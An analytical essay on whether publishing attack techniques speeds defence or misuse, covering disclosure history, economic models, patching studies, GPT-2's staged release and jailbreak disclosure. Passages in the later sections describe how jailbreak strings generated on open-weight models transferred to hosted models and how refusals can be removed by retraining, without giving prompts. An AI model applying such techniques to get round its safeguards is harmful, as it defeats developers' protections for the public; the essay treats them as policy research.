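# Does Teaching Attack Techniques to the Public Speed Defense or Spread Misuse?

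## What counts as teaching an attack, and how a flaw gets fixed

An attack technique is a method for making a computer system do something its owner did not allow. Security researchers publish such methods in papers and on mailing lists, universities teach them in courses, and hobbyists explain them in videos. Many depend on a vulnerability, a flaw in software that makes the attack possible. Programmers can use this knowledge to fix flaws and intruders can use it to exploit them, and people in the field have argued for decades over how much of it the public should have.

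Some people argue that wide knowledge of attacks forces faster repair, because a company can ignore a private letter about a flaw more easily than a public one. Customers who know of the flaw can also protect themselves. Others argue that publication lets people carry out attacks they could not have managed alone. The two sides clashed in autumn 2001, after a year in which several worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) had spread across the internet. Culp (2001), manager of Microsoft's Security Response Center, wrote in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* that all of those worms used flaws for which somebody had already published step-by-step instructions. Some even reused the published code and file names. The security specialist Schneier (2001) replied in *Crypto-Gram, November 15, 2001* that when flaws were usually kept secret, vendors had left many unrepaired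 for years, and that attackers had sometimes known of a flaw months before its maker did.

Both men could be right. Schneier pictured the danger from a flaw as a curve over time. It rises as more people learn of the flaw, jumps when someone writes a tool that exploits it automatically, and falls, though never to zero, once the vendor issues a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. The total danger is the area under the curve. People keep a flaw secret to hold the curve low, or publish it to make the curve shorter. Which approach leaves the smaller area depends on quantities that neither man measured.

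### Four levels, three audiences

"Teaching an attack" covers acts that leave very different amounts of work to the learner. Suppose, as an invented example, that many small clinics take bookings with a program named Slotbook. Slotbook checks who a visitor is on its front page but fails to check again on the page that displays a patient's record. Someone who knows this could publish it in four ways:

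- A notice tells people that the weakness exists: Slotbook 4.1 lets strangers read patient records, so install version 4.2.
- An explanation tells them how it works, namely that the program checks identity on one page and not on another. A competent programmer could now find the spot, and the maker of a rival booking program could look for the same mistake in its own code.
- A recipe lists what to type, in what order, and what reply to expect. A patient reader with no idea why it works could follow it against one clinic.
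- A tool asks for a clinic's web address and returns the records. Its user could try a thousand clinics in an afternoon.

An exploit is working code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Researchers often write one as a proof of concept, to show that a flaw is real.

Culp wanted disclosure to stop at a notice telling users which products have the flaw, how much damage it allows and how to protect themselves. He compared this to taking an aspirin, which doesn't require knowing how to cause a headache. Schneier thought a notice alone was too weak, because vendors had a record of dismissing vague reports as unreal and detailed reports without code as theoretical. He wanted demonstration code published, partly so that outsiders could verify that a patch worked. But he agreed that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible and possibly criminal, so the two disagreed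 about publishing technical details and demonstration code, which go further than a notice but stop short of a finished tool.

The debate has since narrowed further. In *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*, a developer of security defences takes it as settled that explanations should be published after a delay, asks only whether to add a working exploit, and concludes that the answer is usually yes. Many people who build defences cannot write an exploit from a description, so a finished one gives them a ready test of whether the bug is still open. If the exploit works, the flaw is there, though a failed attempt doesn't prove that it is gone. Full write-ups also suggest protections against whole families of attack. The argument about testing rests on the same point as Culp's complaint, that a recipe helps people who lack the skill to write it, because those people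 include many defenders.

The levels are also hard to keep separate. In *just what is full disclosure...?*, a post to the Bugtraq mailing list, Hobbit (1994) preferred an explanation that points to the faulty lines of code over a ready-made script. Hobbit objected that "any idiot" could run a script and that it taught nobody what was wrong, but conceded that another reader could work out the script from the explanation and pass it around. For AI models, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, distinguish publications that merely document a weakness from those that materially reduce the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. They published scores and broad categories of attack, and withheld the prompts, templates and code.

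The audience also matters. Specialists write, test or defend the software, and can often act on what they learn. Students have a teacher who knows their names, picks the exercises and can set rules. "Anyone online" includes every attacker with a connection, but also defenders whom no private list would reach. One such defender, der Mouse, describes in *full disclosure* (1994) running one machine on NetBSD, a free operating system that its users maintain, and another on an old release that there was no money to upgrade. Der Mouse had no vendor to wait for, and could fix a hole only by reading about it.

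Telling only a small group about a flaw can also cause problems. In 2001 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University, gave vendors 45 days before it published a flaw but told paying subscribers at once. Schneier was uneasy about creating such a group of insiders. Teaching an attack to thirty students on a closed practice network also differs from teaching it in a popular video, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

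### From discovery to an installed patch

If all went well, the Slotbook flaw would pass through the stages below. They are adapted from CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, with a separate row for the exploit.

| Stage | What happens | How publication could speed repair | How publication could speed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone notices that strangers can read records | People who have studied similar flaws find this one sooner | Attackers study the same material |
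| Report | The finder tells the maker, who checks the claim | The prospect of publication gives the maker a deadline | A leak reaches attackers before any patch exists |
| Patch written | The maker changes the code and tests it | Outsiders can check the repair | A comparison of old and new code reveals the flaw |
| Disclosure | The public learns of the flaw | Clinics learn that they must update | Attackers learn where to look |
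| Exploit published | A recipe or tool appears | Clinics and developers can test their own systems | People who could not have written it can use it |
| Patch installed | Each clinic updates its copy | Publicity prods the slow ones | Clinics that have not updated are easy targets |

Real flaws often go through these stages in a different order. Attackers may exploit a flaw before it is publicly disclosed, which is called zero-day exploitation. A fix may also become visible before it protects anyone. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) describes how Firefox developers usually put a patch in a public code repository, merge it into the release versions, and then ship the update. Outsiders can therefore read the patch while every user is still exposed. The patch gap is the time from when a fix becomes visible until users have it installed. This gap can be almost zero when the vendor runs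 the software itself, because such a vendor can deploy a fix without any user hearing of it, as CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* points out.

Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, followed three case studies through these stages using CERT/CC's incident records from 1996 to 1999. One concerned phf, a small directory program that came with two web servers. The person who found the flaw in phf posted the details to Bugtraq in February 1996, and advisories explaining the fix followed within weeks. A script that exploited the flaw appeared in June. Reported intrusions climbed in August and continued until November 1998. The script only downloaded the server's password file, although the flaw allowed far more. Most of the reported incidents involved only that download, which suggested to Arbaugh and colleagues that the intruders were running a tool they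 did not understand.

In all three case studies, patches were available at least a month before sites reported intrusions, and Arbaugh and colleagues concluded that automation, rather than disclosure alone, set off widespread attacks. They granted that a script has to follow disclosure, so disclosure may still be an indirect cause. Their conclusion is also limited because they chose the three vulnerabilities with the most incidents, which leaves out every disclosed flaw that attackers ignored. And they counted any simplification of the attack as "scripting", including written cookbooks, so their result cannot separate the effect of written instructions from that of automated tools.

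A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce what its developer trained or set it to refuse. Developers usually fix one by retraining the model or adjusting the filters around it, rather than by correcting a faulty line of code. Google describes this as long-term work, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, think developers can often do it quickly from a few examples. A developer that hosts its model can change it for all users at once, but Maple and colleagues note that nobody can centrally patch an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change.

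### From lock-picking to coordinated disclosure

The argument is older than computers. In 1851 the American locksmith A. C. Hobbs picked a Chubb lock and a Bramah lock that the English trade had thought secure. The Bramah lock took him 51 hours over 16 days, according to Mental Floss' *The Man Who Picked Victorian London's Unpickable Lock*. That September The Spectator's *Locks Ruined* compared the merchants' dismay to Spain's at losing Gibraltar.

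Some people then doubted whether anyone should discuss weak locks in print. Hobbs and Dodd answered in their 1853 *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* that "Rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more than a book could teach them, so silence harmed only honest owners. Hobbs had introduced new locks of his own by then. Price, in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, wrote that Hobbs had "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it", provided the man had the tools and the dexterity. But Price also observed that the Encyclopaedia Britannica had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier, and that very few people knew. A technique can therefore be in print for years without reaching the people who would use it, and a famous demonstration can quickly bring it to their attention.

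The same quarrel arose over software. From 1988, people who found a flaw could send it to CERT/CC, which verified it, alerted the vendor and published the details once a fix existed. As Schneier tells it, vendors then had no reason to hurry, and some threatened researchers who wanted to go public. Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, immediately publishing all the details on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, whether or not a fix existed. Defenders of the practice pointed to rediscovery, the chance that someone else will independently find a vulnerability that is still secret. According to an article from the computing association USENIX (1999), whatever one person finds, someone else has probably found already or will find.

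There was little evidence that disclosure got patches out faster. In the 1994 Bugtraq exchange that der Mouse joined, one contributor wrote that it did. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, replied that he had yet to see proof and asked for verifiable evidence of faster patches of good quality. Staff at computer companies had told him that the only effect of disclosure was that they sometimes released fixes with less testing. der Mouse objected that company staff would naturally give a one-sided account, but did not supply the evidence.

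By the end of the decade, a middle course was emerging. Aleph One (1999), in *Administrivia*, advised Bugtraq's readers to contact the vendor first, allow one or two weeks for a response, and post to the list if none came. Schneier also favoured giving a few weeks' notice. These practices led to coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and the public later, usually after a fix or a fixed deadline (90 days is now common). Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as a hard-won compromise between researchers and vendors. Researchers still differ over whether to publish an explanation or a working exploit when the waiting period ends.

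### What an answer has to measure

Four quantities would let someone compare the two effects. The first is time to patch, which runs from when the vendor learns of a flaw to when it releases a fix. If publication puts pressure on vendors, this time should get shorter. The second is time to install, which runs from the release of the fix to when users have installed it. A faster patch helps little if users are slow to install it. According to Culp, some patches against the 2001 worms had been available for as much as a year when the worms struck.

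The most direct measure of harm is the number of attacks before and after each stage. A related measure is time to exploit, the interval from a vulnerability's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack. It is negative when the attack came first. The last measure is the number and skill of the attackers. A published tool that saves an expert group an afternoon does less damage than one that enables a thousand newcomers to carry out attacks, even if the number of attacks in the first month is the same.

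Public data omit many of the dates needed to track how a flaw gets fixed. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) assembled open data on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They found a disclosure date for 98% of them and dated evidence of a patch for 15.7%, but no dates on which vendors received reports. Without those dates, nobody can use the data to calculate time to patch, strictly defined, for any of these flaws. Organisations also don't publish the dates on which they install patches. Most of the attack dates record when a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be long after the first attack.

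Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that about 40% of the attack dates in their first measurement were actually the dates when someone published exploit code. Correcting them cut the number of flaws that appeared to have been exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86. Data with this error would count the publication of exploit code, the suspected cause of attacks, as an attack.

Even reliable dates would have to be compared with what would have happened if the finder had kept quiet, and that depends most on rediscovery. If attackers would have found the Slotbook flaw within a month anyway, an early notice does the clinics little harm and may prevent a good deal. If the flaw would otherwise have gone unnoticed for ten years, the notice itself prompts attackers to try to exploit it before the clinics can fix it.

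## What theory says about when disclosure helps

The comparison depends on both rediscovery and the vendor's behavior, because a deadline that doesn't make the vendor act faster only gives attackers a date to wait for. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) includes both factors in an economic model.

### Why a vendor left alone is slow

In the model, a public body such as CERT/CC tells the vendor about a flaw and decides how long to keep it secret. The vendor then decides when to release a patch. It bears the full cost of patching quickly, which requires pulling programmers off other work. Until the patch arrives, attackers who know of the flaw can harm customers. The vendor may lose some reputation and sales as a result, but its customers bear the rest of the damage. The vendor therefore tends to patch later than it would if it had to pay for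 all the damage.

A deadline gives the vendor more reason to patch quickly. Once it passes, every attacker can learn of the flaw, so customers lose more each day and the vendor's share of the loss grows too. Arora and colleagues found that the public body should generally set a shorter deadline than the vendor would choose for itself.

The best deadline generally falls between publishing at once and never publishing. If the body publishes at once, customers are exposed until the vendor writes a patch, which takes time even under pressure. If it never publishes, it gives up its leverage over the vendor while attackers keep looking for the flaw. The best deadline depends on how much faster the vendor works under pressure and how soon attackers would find the flaw on their own.

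In one extension of the model, a longer secret period does not always produce a better patch, although vendors often ask for more time to test. In another, some users can protect themselves before a patch exists, for instance by switching off the faulty feature. Publication then does less damage, so the body can set a shorter deadline. But the shorter deadline exposes users who cannot protect themselves, and their losses can be large enough to leave society worse off overall.

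### A worked example

Invented numbers for the Slotbook flaw can show how these forces trade off. A researcher reports the flaw to the maker on day 0. While the flaw is secret, it does no harm until an attacker rediscovers it, and then it does 1 unit of harm a day. While it is public and unpatched, it does 10 units a day. The example assumes that the patch ends all harm on the day it appears, ignoring the time clinics take to install it.

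Without a deadline, the maker releases the patch on day 180. With a 90-day deadline, it releases the patch on day 80 in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, it releases it on day 100, after ten days of public exposure.

Let r be the daily rate of rediscovery. The probability that an attacker has found the flaw by day t is 1 - e^(-rt), where e is about 2.718. Adding up that probability over T days of secrecy gives the expected harm:

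**T - (1 - e^(-rT))/r**

If attackers had known of the flaw from the start, the harm would be T. The subtracted term is the average number of those days before anyone rediscovers the flaw.

At a rate of 0.1% a day, 180 days of secrecy lead to a loss of about 15.3 units. With the deadline, the loss is 3.1 if the patch arrives on day 80. If the patch is late, the loss is 3.9 over the 90 secret days plus 100 over the ten public days. Weighting these two outcomes by 90% and 10% gives 13.2, slightly less than the loss from secrecy. The same steps give the other rows.

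| Rediscovery rate | Share of vendors late | Harm without a deadline | Harm with a 90-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a day | 10% | 15.3 | 13.2 |
| 2% a day | 10% | 131 | 51 |
| 0.1% a day | 20% | 15.3 | 23.3 |
| 2% a day | 20% | 131 | 62 |

At the low rate, the result depends on how many vendors are late. Their ten days of exposure account for 10 of the 13.2 units, so doubling their number would make the deadline the worse policy. The two policies tie when about 12% of vendors are late. At the high rate, attackers find the flaw after 50 days on average, and the 180-day wait causes most of the harm. The deadline would then be the better policy even if 80% of vendors were late.

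The size of the jump in daily harm on publication matters as much. If a public flaw did 5 units of harm a day instead of 10, the deadline would lead to less harm than secrecy at the low rate even with 20% of vendors late (13.3 units against 15.3). The result also depends on how much the deadline speeds up the maker, which we can learn only by measuring real vendors. If Slotbook's maker had been going to patch on day 100 anyway, secrecy would have led to only 4.8 units of harm at the low rate, less than the deadline would have.

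Instant publication causes 10 units of harm for every day without a patch, so it would match the 90-day deadline only if the vendor finished the patch in a little over a day at the low rate, or about five days at the high rate. A researcher who gave late vendors ten more days would cut the harm at the low rate from 13.2 units to 3.3, provided that vendors did not learn to count on the extension and slow down.

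### How far the argument from rediscovery goes

In the example, rediscovery is a strong reason to set a deadline when attackers would otherwise find the flaw within weeks. If 10% of vendors are late, a deadline does more harm than good once the chance of rediscovery falls below about 0.08% a day, or roughly one in four over a year. The case for a deadline therefore depends on how soon attackers would find the flaw, not just on whether they eventually would. Anything that makes flaws easier to find, including AI agents that search code, raises the chance of rediscovery and strengthens that case.

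It also matters who rediscovers a flaw. A spy agency that finds the Slotbook flaw may use it quietly against a few targets, whereas publication makes it available to everyone. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) object to judging a publication by what the most capable attackers could have worked out for themselves. They would consider all likely wrongdoers, many of whom have far less talent and money.

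Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a related excuse, that another researcher is about to publish the same thing anyway. Every researcher in a field could say this about the others, and then nobody would hold anything back. They think researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

### When secrecy protects

Publication multiplied the daily harm by ten in the example, but secrecy helps a great deal in some settings and very little in others. Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security policy in the Clinton White House, tried to explain why in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). Computer specialists say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships, and Swire set out conditions under which each group would be right.

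His main illustration is a pit covered with leaves, dug across a path to catch trespassers. It may well catch the first one, but it works less well against someone who has already walked round it or heard from friends where it is. How well a hidden defence works therefore depends on whether attackers can try more than once, learn from each attempt, and share what they learn. If they can do none of these, every attack is in effect a first attack and secrecy works.

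Software sold to millions of people meets none of the conditions under which secrecy helps. A hacker can try one attack after another on a private copy, at almost no cost, and post whatever works. Secrecy also makes flaws harder to fix. If Microsoft wanted to fix a flaw in its Outlook email program by telling only authorised technicians, it would have to tell thousands of people, and one of them would probably leak it.

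Some secrets stay useful even on computers, such as passwords and encryption keys. Concealing surveillance also helps, because intruders discover a barrier when it blocks them but may not notice that they are being watched. An organisation can therefore publish the design of its firewall and still conceal how it watches for intruders.

Swire also found that knowledge spreads among attackers more slowly than the slogan implies. Security experts told him that many attackers were "script kiddies", who followed other people's instructions and could not tell why a step had failed. He saw this as a limited case for obscurity. The person who finds a flaw would say nothing until a patch exists, then describe the flaw in terms that professionals can use but most script kiddies cannot.

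Swire later arranged these ideas by how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. Publishing makes sense when it helps defenders a lot and attackers little, which he called the Open Source paradigm. Secrecy makes sense in the opposite case, the Military paradigm. Where disclosure would help both sides a lot, defenders may do best to share the information within a trusted group, and where it would help neither, it hardly matters. Defenders gain most from publication when there are many users, when they can't be told without attackers finding out too, and when no commander can order them to install a fix. The clinics that run Slotbook fit that description well. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) told readers of a disclosure mailing list that both slogans are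 often wrong.

Swire's argument is weak where it relies on someone estimating what attackers know. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack, 2004) argues that this is harder than Swire allowed. Outsiders can hardly judge how well the underground trade in flaws works, and a defender who underestimates how quickly attackers learn will make bad decisions. Shostack also thought that attackers need only enough information to get started. Swire replied that, if so, attackers are closer to already knowing everything useful, and there is less reason for secrecy.

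The security researcher Aitel (2004) argued that anyone can run a program as many times as an attack requires. Swire answered that this is not true when the program runs on someone else's machine and the attacker lacks continuous access to it. They were discussing ordinary software, but the same distinction now applies to AI models, some of which a company hosts and others of which anyone can download.

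### Who can use the knowledge, and what defenders can do with it

Shevlane and Dafoe split Swire's two quantities, help to attackers and help to defenders, into parts to examine case by case. Their framework covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it, not the other benefits of open science, so a publication that fails their test might still be worthwhile.

In theory, publication helps attackers little if they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing of it from one another. To use what is published, attackers also have to come across it and understand it, and it has to be nearly sufficient by itself. A result that still requires a laboratory and years of practice helps few criminals. Attackers can also use some defensive knowledge, for example by studying a detector's design to learn how to avoid it.

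Together, these conditions imply that a publication most helps attackers of intermediate ability, who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". Very capable attackers could have found the knowledge on their own, and very weak ones cannot use it.

Which attackers benefit from a disclosure depends on what the researcher releases. An idea that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had helps everyone below them who can apply it. A finished exploit that takes no skill to run helps even beginners. A single paper can therefore help several groups if it contains both an explanation and a tool. A strong insight helps skilled attackers who fell just short of it, and code helps less skilled ones.

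Defenders, too, may already know about an attack before it is published. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which ones matter, but redundant when a technology has one obvious misuse. Publication does more good if it brings more people to work on a fix. They can accomplish little unless a fix is possible, though, and a fix protects few people if it is hard to distribute.

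Shevlane and Dafoe think that these tests usually favour disclosing software flaws, at least after the vendor has had time to prepare. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding such flaws on their own.

The case for disclosure is weaker for locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The researcher said there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, and someone would have had to change the locks building by building. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. The case is weaker still for nuclear engineering, because the design of a centrifuge (a machine for enriching uranium) helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour defend against one.

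The framework has no numbers, and two careful people could weigh the same factors differently. It is most useful for showing which fact a disagreement depends on.

### GPT-2 and the limits of the software analogy

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after a dispute over GPT-2, a program that OpenAI had trained to continue any piece of text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full 1.5-billion-parameter model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released a much smaller version and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using a common name for coordinated disclosure. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that these stages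 were meant to allow time to study risks and benefits before each larger release.

Many language researchers disliked the decision. Howard (2019) reports in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that some said the model was nothing special and OpenAI only wanted media attention. Oren Etzioni, whose institute also released a text generator in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that AI research could not progress sustainably unless researchers considered how their releases might be misused.

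Critics drew on computer security as much as OpenAI had. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, while OpenAI was taking many months. The team behind Grover, a fake-news generator built for research, said that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat.

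Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides had borrowed too much from software security. Delaying publication of a software flaw gives its vendor time to write a patch, but no vendor could fix the public's habit of believing fluent writing. In one case they cite, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. The vulnerability was that people recognise each other by voice, a habit that is useful and hard to give up. Warning the public may also do harm if it teaches people to distrust true information.

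Detectors were the nearest thing to a patch, but they were not accurate enough. In August 2019 OpenAI estimated that a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached the low to mid-90s at best. That November it published a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, and acknowledged that releasing it would also help people evade it.

The students were right that others could copy the model. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, but none had yet released a full-sized version to the public. A spammer who could run a finished model but not train one was in the Goldilocks zone, and gained nothing from an unreleased copy. The critics' argument was therefore stronger against the claim that OpenAI could prevent misuse than against the claim that it could delay misuse.

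When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" of the smaller ones. The danger may have been exaggerated, or the smaller models may have been too weak to be worth misusing. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not see every threat. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

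### A software flaw and two kinds of jailbreak

Their warning was about releasing an AI capability that people could turn against society. Knowledge of a jailbreak is different because it concerns a weakness in a product that has a maker, so part of the software analogy applies again. How much of it applies depends on who runs the model.

| | Software flaw | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Jailbreak of an open-weight model |
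|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Often, though it may take months or years | Often, since anyone with an account can experiment | Very likely, since they can experiment in private without limit |
| Can they apply it? | Many need a recipe or tool | Easily, if the publication includes the exact wording | Yes, if they can run the model, though skilled users can strip out safeguards instead |
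| Does a fix exist? | Usually, and it is complete | Often a partial one, since variants may still work | For later versions, but not for copies already downloaded |
| How costly is it to spread? | Cheap to send, but users may be slow to install it | Almost free, because the developer changes its own system | Impossible to impose on anyone who doesn't want it |

For the software flaw, the factors favour telling the vendor first, setting a deadline and publishing afterwards, as in the Slotbook example. The deadline is useful because the vendor controls the repair and might otherwise put it off.

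Users don't have to install fixes to a hosted model, so the installation delay that the example ignored doesn't arise, and if repairs take days, a 90-day wait is longer than the developer needs. The developer can also watch for suspicious requests and limit them, which partly restores the conditions in which secrecy helps, as Swire told Aitel. But the fix may be incomplete. If publishing one jailbreak teaches people a whole family of jailbreaks, harm continues after the patch, and the formula's assumption that everything stops on day T no longer holds. In that case, a researcher could do more good by giving the developer the full details and the public a general description.

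Open-weight models fit the software pattern least well. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) applies Shevlane and Dafoe's factors to them and concludes, again tentatively, that releasing powerful models favours attackers more than releasing ordinary software does. People who want harmful output have good reason to keep an old version, which the developer cannot recall, and no deadline can limit how long they use it.

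But a published jailbreak may add little to what such people can already do. Seger and colleagues note that anyone with roughly a graduate course's knowledge of machine learning can remove an open-weight model's refusals altogether by retraining it. The Goldilocks zone for a jailbreak is then limited to people who can run the model, or use a copy that somebody else runs, but cannot retrain it. Among defenders, businesses that offer the model to customers can add a filter once they know what to look for, and the developer can train its next model to resist the attack.

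A jailbreak found on one model can also work on others. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used the parameters of two open-weight models to generate character strings that overcame refusals, then found that the strings also worked on hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A researcher who finds such an attack on an open-weight model may therefore have several vendors to warn before publishing.

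## Whether software makers fix flaws sooner once they are public

In 1994 Eugene Spafford asked Bugtraq's readers for evidence that disclosure brings faster patches, and nobody supplied any. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) later estimated the effect in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the security website that hosted Bugtraq. They counted a flaw as disclosed if information about it became public before the vendor issued a patch. They found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

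The 137% describes a change in the hazard rate, which here is the chance that a patch is released on a given day if it has not been released yet. Suppose Slotbook's maker has a 1% chance of releasing its patch on any given day while the flaw is secret, so that the patch takes 100 days on average. If publication raises the daily chance by 137%, to 2.37%, the average falls to about 42 days. The chance of a patch by day 90 rises from 60% to 88%. Within a year the maker would almost certainly have released a patch either way, so publication mostly affects how soon it arrives.

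Researchers use hazard rates to study patching speed because some flaws are still unpatched when the data end. Averaging the times for completed patches would leave out the slowest vendors. A hazard model can count each unpatched flaw for as long as researchers tracked it, and it can also handle a flaw that becomes public partway through that period.

The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), agrees with the earlier one. It found that disclosure increased the hazard rate nearly two and a half times, with consistent results from a second public data set. In both versions, open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones, and severe flaws got patches sooner. Vendors also patched faster when CERT/CC had handled the flaw. The 2006 paper suggests that CERT/CC communicated better with vendors and that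 its analysis was useful to them, so vendors may have patched faster partly because they got a good private report.

Getting a patch 29 days sooner would not by itself justify publishing a flaw at once. In the Slotbook example, a public flaw did 10 units of harm a day. If the maker took 60 days to patch the flaw in secret and 31 days once it was public, the public flaw would do 310 units of harm before the patch, compared with at most 60 for the secret one, even if an attacker had known of it from the first day.

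### Why the raw data point the other way

A simple plot of the data suggests that vendors patch flaws more slowly once they are public. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) uses data released by Arora and colleagues to plot a survival curve, which shows the share of flaws still unpatched after each number of days. It describes the data as 2001 to 2003 records from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of known flaws. Publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched longer than those that only the vendor had heard about.

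The post offers an explanation. People tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix dangerous flaws first. Invented numbers show how this could hide a real benefit from publication:

| | Private reports | Average wait | Public disclosures | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe flaws | 80 | 30 days | 20 | 20 days |
| Mild flaws | 20 | 100 days | 80 | 70 days |
| All flaws | 100 | 44 days | 100 | 60 days |

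Publication leads software makers to fix both severe and mild flaws sooner. Flaws in the public group still take 16 days longer to fix overall, because most of them are mild, and makers fix mild flaws more slowly. A regression that controls for severity compares flaws of the same severity, so it can find the benefit that the raw curve does not show.

Shape of Code then fits such a regression, a Cox model, which estimates how each characteristic multiplies the hazard rate. The printed results indicate that privately disclosed flaws were patched sooner, although the author concludes that their patches took 35% longer, which would support the popular belief that publicity speeds fixes. Private disclosure has a positive coefficient, and when the event under study is a patch, a positive coefficient means a higher daily chance of a patch and therefore a shorter wait. Open-source vendors also have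 a positive coefficient, which fits what Arora and colleagues found about them only if positive means faster.

With that correction, the coefficients imply that a privately disclosed flaw of average severity had 2.8 times the hazard rate for being patched of a public one in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. Publication was associated with faster patching only in 2003. The author calls the quality of the model very poor, so these numbers don't refute Arora and colleagues, but they suggest that the result is sensitive to the choice of controls and that the 137% is less certain than it looks.

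Statistical controls can adjust only for recorded factors. A researcher may publish a flaw because the vendor has ignored it for months, in which case the slow response caused the disclosure. The data would not show this, so publication would look less effective at speeding up patches than it was. A vendor may also rush out a patch because a researcher has threatened to publish next week. The patch would then be attributed to secrecy, even though the threat of publication prompted it.

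### Severity and the law

How quickly vendors patch a flaw also varies with the kind of damage it allows. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) applied a similar survival model to records from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's computer emergency team and vendors' websites. Vendors were quicker to patch flaws that seriously threatened confidentiality or integrity than flaws that threatened availability. At Slotbook, a stranger who reads a patient's record breaches confidentiality, one who alters it damages integrity, and one who crashes the booking page takes away availability.

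Newer data on open-source projects only partly support this. In *The Secret Life of CVEs*, Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025) studied about 22,700 catalogued flaws and found a median time to fix of 34 days. Projects took a median of 44 days to fix flaws that did not affect integrity and 28 or 29 days to fix those that did, while effects on confidentiality and availability made little difference. Differences between projects mattered more. Projects with over a thousand contributors took a median of 68 days, compared with 24 to 28 for smaller ones. All these associations were weak, and Przymus and colleagues excluded fixes made more than a year after a flaw was published.

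Temizkan and colleagues also found that vendors patch faster under legislative pressure. This fits the economic model, in which vendors delay because their customers bear most of the damage. A law that makes delay more costly to vendors could achieve some of the speedup that publication brings, without revealing flaws to attackers.

### What a deadline does before anything is public

Arora and colleagues' result concerns flaws that became public before a patch existed, and these are now a minority, at least in open-source software. Li and Paxson (2018), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, examined over 3,000 flaws in 682 open-source projects and found that developers had written fixes for 79% of them by the time of disclosure. About a quarter of the others still had no fix 30 days later, so disclosure did not always lead to a quick fix. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd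 Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024), a study of 312 flaws in Java software, also found that most vendors release a fix before they announce the flaw.

Publication could speed up these repairs only in advance, as a threat. Several security organisations began setting disclosure deadlines around 2010. In *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?*, McQueen, Wright and Wellman (2011) found indirect evidence that deadlines of 45 and 60 days might not be practical. Wright, in a University of Idaho thesis, found no evidence that deadlines under six months were effective. However, the deadlines were still new, so there was little experience to judge them by.

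Google's Project Zero team looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. Project Zero (2019) says its researchers had spent over a decade letting vendors choose when to publish flaws, and that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team then gave vendors 90 days before it published a flaw, and from February 2015 it allowed 14 more if the vendor had committed to shipping a fix in that time. It reports that one vendor later responded 40% faster to reports about the same product over a seven-year period, and that another released security updates twice as often.

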